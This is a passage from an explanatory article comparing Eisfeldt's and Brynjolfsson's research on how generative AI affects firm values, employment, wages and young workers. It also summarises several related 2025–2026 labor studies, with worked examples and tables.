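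The capital in that study was mostly useful to highly skilled workers, but generative AI can do parts of those workers' analytical work, so it may not have the same effect. The firm-value study also found fewer job postings for exposed workers.

Some exposed workers would gain from higher share prices because they are paid partly in equity. Eisfeldt, Falato and colleagues (2024) report in conference slides, *Equity Pay Beyond the C-Suite*, that 84% of firms give equity to employees below the top executives, and that companies have implicitly promised about 11% of their market value to employees. If exposed firms are typical, about $11 of every $100 in market value they gained after ChatGPT's release belongs to their employees.

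That money doesn't necessarily go to the workers who lose out. The twenty most exposed occupations include computer programmers and mathematicians, but also telemarketers, bookkeeping clerks, payroll clerks and secretaries. A programmer at a technology company may well own some of its shares, while a telemarketer probably doesn't. The averages from manufacturing can't show which of these workers own shares, because the high-skilled group there consists of non-production workers, which includes office clerks as well as engineers. Neither line of research matches individual workers' equity to their exposure.

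Even programmers with shares may gain less than it appears. People who lose their jobs usually forfeit their unvested shares. According to the abstract of the equity-pay study, firms also differ widely in how much equity they grant, these differences last for years, and the firms that use equity most adjust it to offset rises and falls in the share price. A price jump therefore benefits employees who already hold shares, but new grants may not be any more generous.

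### Human oversight as a bottleneck

Eisfeldt was more optimistic about workers on Jonathan Treussard's podcast *Treussard Talks* on April 29, 2026. She argued that people still have to decide what AI should do, give it instructions and check the results. As AI makes everything else faster, this work limits how much a company can produce. In an excerpt that Treussard published in May in the newsletter Wealth Empowered (2026), Eisfeldt said this work would become "a highly compensated task".

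This can be true even if AI substitutes for most of the workers. Imagine a consulting team that works 400 hours a week. Each report takes 30 hours to draft and 10 hours to plan and check, so the team produces 10 reports a week. If AI does the drafting at little cost and cheaper reports bring in twice as many orders, the hours needed for oversight (planning and checking) double from 100 to 200 a week, but the team's total hours fall from 400 to 200. To keep everyone busy, the team would have to sell four times as many reports as before.

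Whether oversight also becomes better paid depends on how many of the drafters can plan and check reports. If most can, they will compete for that work and hold down its pay, but if only a few can, they will be able to ask for much more.

The exposure scores fit this distinction. In Eisfeldt and Schubert's example of loan officers, a chatbot can calculate payment schedules, and with extra software it can help assess an applicant's finances, but approving a loan and meeting the applicant both score 0. Jobs that involve coaching or directing other people also tend to be less exposed. Managers outside finance have above-average exposure, but supplemental tasks account for a larger share of it than they do for computer workers. The drop in job postings after the release of Claude Code 2.0 also fits the distinction, because it largely spared senior jobs. None of this shows that pay for oversight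 has risen yet.

It's also unclear whether the gains would go to the people who are already best paid. Across the economy, better-paid occupations are more exposed to AI, but Eisfeldt and Schubert found that within finance, better-paid jobs are less exposed. Nearly all finance jobs require analysis, and those that also require a lot of work with people tend to be less exposed. Within a single occupation, they think AI could narrow pay differences by helping weaker workers catch up, or widen them by letting the best workers do far more.

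The bottleneck also lasts only as long as AI needs people to direct it. If AI could choose its own tasks and reliably check its own work, oversight would lose the scarcity that makes it valuable.

Eisfeldt described the bottleneck but also told Treussard that AI would "clearly" have distributional effects, that people would find it hard to adjust, and that "we have to get ahead of" the fallout because the technology is improving and spreading so quickly. In the consulting example, drafters might eventually learn to plan and check reports, but the team could stop needing their drafting long before then.

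## How Eisfeldt's reading compares with Brynjolfsson's

Eisfeldt's hope that overseeing AI will become well-paid work resembles an argument that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson made before ChatGPT existed. He argued that AI does more for workers when it adds to what they can do than when it copies them. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Eisfeldt presented the firm-value study in November 2024.

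Brynjolfsson warned that companies had too many reasons to use AI to replace workers rather than help them, and his latest payroll data show fewer young people working in jobs exposed to AI. So the difference between him and Eisfeldt is not simply that she expects AI to replace workers and he expects it to help them.

### Copying workers or adding to what they can do

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, distinguished between automation, which copies something people already do, and augmentation, which lets them do something they couldn't do before. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson worried that the better machines imitate people, the easier it is to replace them. Workers would then lose the bargaining power they need to claim a share of the gains, and have no way to get it back.

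He also argued that augmentation creates more value than automation. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of clay pots and horse carts but nothing like modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, which also brought new work. He cited an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

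Even so, he thought that engineers, managers and governments all favored automation too much. Engineers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task can be done. Managers often find it easier to cut costs than to find new customers. The US tax code also favors capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, and a company without employees pays no payroll tax.

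Brynjolfsson added that many investors prefer businesses that can grow without hiring. If Eisfeldt is right about why exposed firms gained value, investors behaved much as Brynjolfsson had described.

Augmentation doesn't always raise demand for workers, though, as one of his own examples shows. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much farther in an hour, so airlines would have needed fewer pilots if demand for flights had stayed the same. They employed more only because people wanted to fly so much more.

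### Why higher output per worker is not enough

Brynjolfsson's best-known evidence that AI helps workers has the same limitation. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for an American software company. The company gave different agents an AI assistant at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

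The researchers used records of 3 million chats to compare each agent's results before and after getting the assistant with those of agents who did not yet have it. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months on the job who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who did not. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

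Some of the improvement came from learning. When the software failed and made no suggestions, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it. Newer agents also became less likely to quit.

These results show that AI made the agents more productive, but not that the company wanted more of them. Suppose a contractor has 100 agents who each resolve 2 chats an hour, and AI raises that to 2.3. If clients still want 200 chats an hour, it needs only 87 agents.

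It will keep all 100 only if clients buy 15% more chats. Whether they do depends on how far the price falls and how strongly clients respond, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If wages are the only cost and the contractor passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 13% and:

agents needed = 100 × 1.15^(elasticity − 1)

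| Elasticity of demand | Chats sold per hour | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 214 | 93 |
| 1 | 230 | 100 |
| 2 | 265 | 115 |

AI therefore substitutes for the agents when the elasticity is below 1 and complements them when it is above 1, although it makes them equally productive in both cases.

Eisfeldt's explanation of the share prices requires firms to keep some of the gain, and the more they keep, the less likely lower prices are to create enough new work. If the contractor keeps the whole saving as profit, its price doesn't fall and clients have no new reason to buy more, so it needs 87 agents whatever the elasticity.

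Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not answer this question because their data did not include wages, the company's overall demand for labor or the skills of the people it hired. They wrote that companies might respond by hiring more novices or by building AI that needs no human agents.

### What payrolls show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) turned to employment. They used data from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers, to follow millions of workers through September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed, after they controlled for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or growing, and salaries differed little by exposure.

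Customer service was one of the occupations where young workers lost ground. In Brynjolfsson's earlier study, new customer-support agents had gained the most from AI. Those agents were mostly in another country and used an older tool, so the two studies cover different workers. But it is quite possible for AI to help beginners do a job and also lead employers to hire fewer of them.

The researchers separated automation from augmentation using Anthropic's classification of conversations with its AI model, Claude, which records whether people mostly hand a task over to Claude or work on it with Claude's help. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly used Claude to automate tasks and grew in those where augmentation was most common.

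**The 2026 update.** Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extended the data to June 2026 and now emphasize a simpler comparison. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 19%

Employment of exposed young workers is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. About half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. On the new measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The older 16% figure measures something different, so it can't be compared with the 19%.

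The researchers found no widespread displacement. Employment across all ages grew by about 6% in their sample, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers lost ground because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

When the researchers compared the two uses of Claude directly, automation mattered most for young workers and augmentation for older ones. One standard deviation more automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, while the same difference in augmentation was associated with growth 2.4 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49.

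These figures don't prove that AI caused the changes, and the researchers don't claim they do. They estimate a gap of 18 percentage points in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The gap falls to 9 points when they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation. That control might remove the effect of a separate problem in the market for graduates, but it might also remove part of AI's own effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

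The gap is also larger in ADP's data than elsewhere. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 percentage points there, against 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was too small to rule out chance. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that estimates controlling for changes in each firm's hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis. The 16% figure from 2025 was an estimate of that kind.

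### Where the two agree and differ

The three studies measure different things, in different years and for different people.

| | Firm-value study (Eisfeldt) | Customer-support study (Brynjolfsson) | Payroll study (Brynjolfsson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Share prices, profits, job postings, employment, hourly wages | Issues resolved per hour | Employment, hiring, base pay |
| When | Two weeks in 2022 for the main price result; 2022–2023 for jobs and wages; to late 2024 for profits | Rollout in late 2020 and early 2021 | January 2021 to June 2026 |
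| For whom | US listed firms and US occupations, without separate results by age | 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines | 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, by age |

Eisfeldt and Brynjolfsson agree that the effect on workers depends on which tasks AI takes over, and both report evidence of substitution and complementarity. Eisfeldt and colleagues sort jobs by whether AI speeds up core or supplemental tasks, while Brynjolfsson's team sorts them by whether people use AI for automation or augmentation. In both studies, the evidence of complementarity is weaker than the evidence of substitution.

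The two methods can classify the same job differently. Writing code is a core task for programmers, so Eisfeldt's method predicts substitution. If programmers mostly write code together with an AI model, Brynjolfsson's method classifies that use as augmentation. Her method relies on fixed ratings of how important each task is, while his relies on how people use one company's model, and that use can change as the model improves.

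Both studies rely mainly on exposure scores from the same rubric by Eloundou and colleagues, so if the rubric is wrong about which jobs AI affects, both could be wrong in the same way. But the payroll study gets similar results for young workers with five other measures. Schubert also told the Atlanta Fed session that firms with higher scores were more likely to mention generative AI skills in their job postings by the end of 2024, which suggests the scores predict AI use.

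Brynjolfsson's team found that employers had adjusted employment rather than base pay. Eisfeldt's results are fairly similar, since the drop in wages was statistically significant only for exposure through core tasks. In Brynjolfsson's payroll data, people who stayed at the same firm got slightly slower raises in more exposed jobs. Those data leave out bonuses and equity, so any cuts to these would not show up.

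Eisfeldt's results don't distinguish younger workers from older ones in the same occupation. In Brynjolfsson's payroll data, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew by about 10% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of the youngest workers fell. The fall in job postings that Eisfeldt found may therefore be mostly a fall in openings for beginners.

Eisfeldt asks what investors expected AI to do to firms' profits, then checks what firms did. Brynjolfsson, who wrote that "the future is not preordained," asks what people should build and how governments should change the incentives. These positions are compatible because investors can correctly expect substitution under today's tax rules and business habits, while different rules could still lead to a different result.

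They seem to disagree more about where the financial gains come from. If augmentation creates more value, one might expect investors to have rewarded it, yet in Eisfeldt's estimates exposure through supplemental tasks went with lower returns. But supplemental exposure is a poor measure of what Brynjolfsson meant by augmentation, because it counts time saved on existing tasks, while he expected most of the value to come from new abilities and products.

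### What other studies find

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied how American firms used AI between 2010 and 2023. They read the résumés of employees who built AI applications, worked out what each application did, and matched it to the tasks of other jobs in the same firm.

Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, so the researchers used variation that the firms did not choose. Some universities began to produce more AI graduates, which made AI cheaper to adopt for firms that had always recruited there.

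They found that AI's effect on an occupation's employment depends partly on how exposure is spread across its tasks. Suppose two occupations each have ten tasks and an average exposure of 30%. In one, AI can fully do three tasks, and workers can spend the time they save on the other seven. In the other, AI can do 30% of every task, so workers have no unaffected tasks to move to. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure lowered an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while the same increase in how concentrated exposure was in a few tasks raised it by about 7.5%.

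This evidence supports Eisfeldt and Brynjolfsson's shared idea that AI can replace people in some tasks without reducing demand for them overall. It also shows, as the firm-value study did not, that firms that adopted AI increased their revenue, profits and employment, and that this growth offset most of the losses in exposed jobs. But the data mostly predate generative AI, which may not have the same effect.

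In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied junior and senior workers in 41 countries, using 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records. They identified companies that had adopted generative AI by looking for advertisements for jobs that involved using it, and compared those companies' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies.

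The junior share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because the number of senior workers grew. If an office has 40 juniors and 60 seniors and hires 10 more seniors, its junior share falls from 40% to 36% although no junior has lost a job. The researchers also found tentative signs that total employment and productivity grew modestly.

That looks more like complementarity for senior workers than substitution for junior ones, whereas in the American payroll data, young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell. Chandar also co-wrote the payroll study, so this isn't a fully independent check, but the data and method are different.

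Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, used administrative records covering nearly all US employers to compare industries and states with different exposure to AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised output by 7%. Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs a person to work with it, and did not change significantly where AI can work alone.

Their results suggest that AI lowered the labor share even though employment did not fall. This does not fit well with a simple account in which firms cut staff while sales stay flat. But the effects began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The researchers cite earlier AI tools for businesses as an explanation for the timing, but exposed occupations also did unusually well during the pandemic, which could explain part of the result.

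Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers, who on average put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The researchers then tested whether job postings and layoffs had changed more in exposed occupations as generative AI spread, and found no statistically significant response in either.

The result for layoffs fits the payroll study, in which employers hired fewer young people but did not let more of them go. The result for postings is a bigger problem for Eisfeldt than for the payroll study, because her case for substitution depends on a decline in postings. An insignificant estimate doesn't rule out a real decline, but the broad one she reports should be easier to detect than a drop in hiring limited to workers aged 22 to 25. They make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so such a drop could easily go unnoticed in figures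 for all ages.
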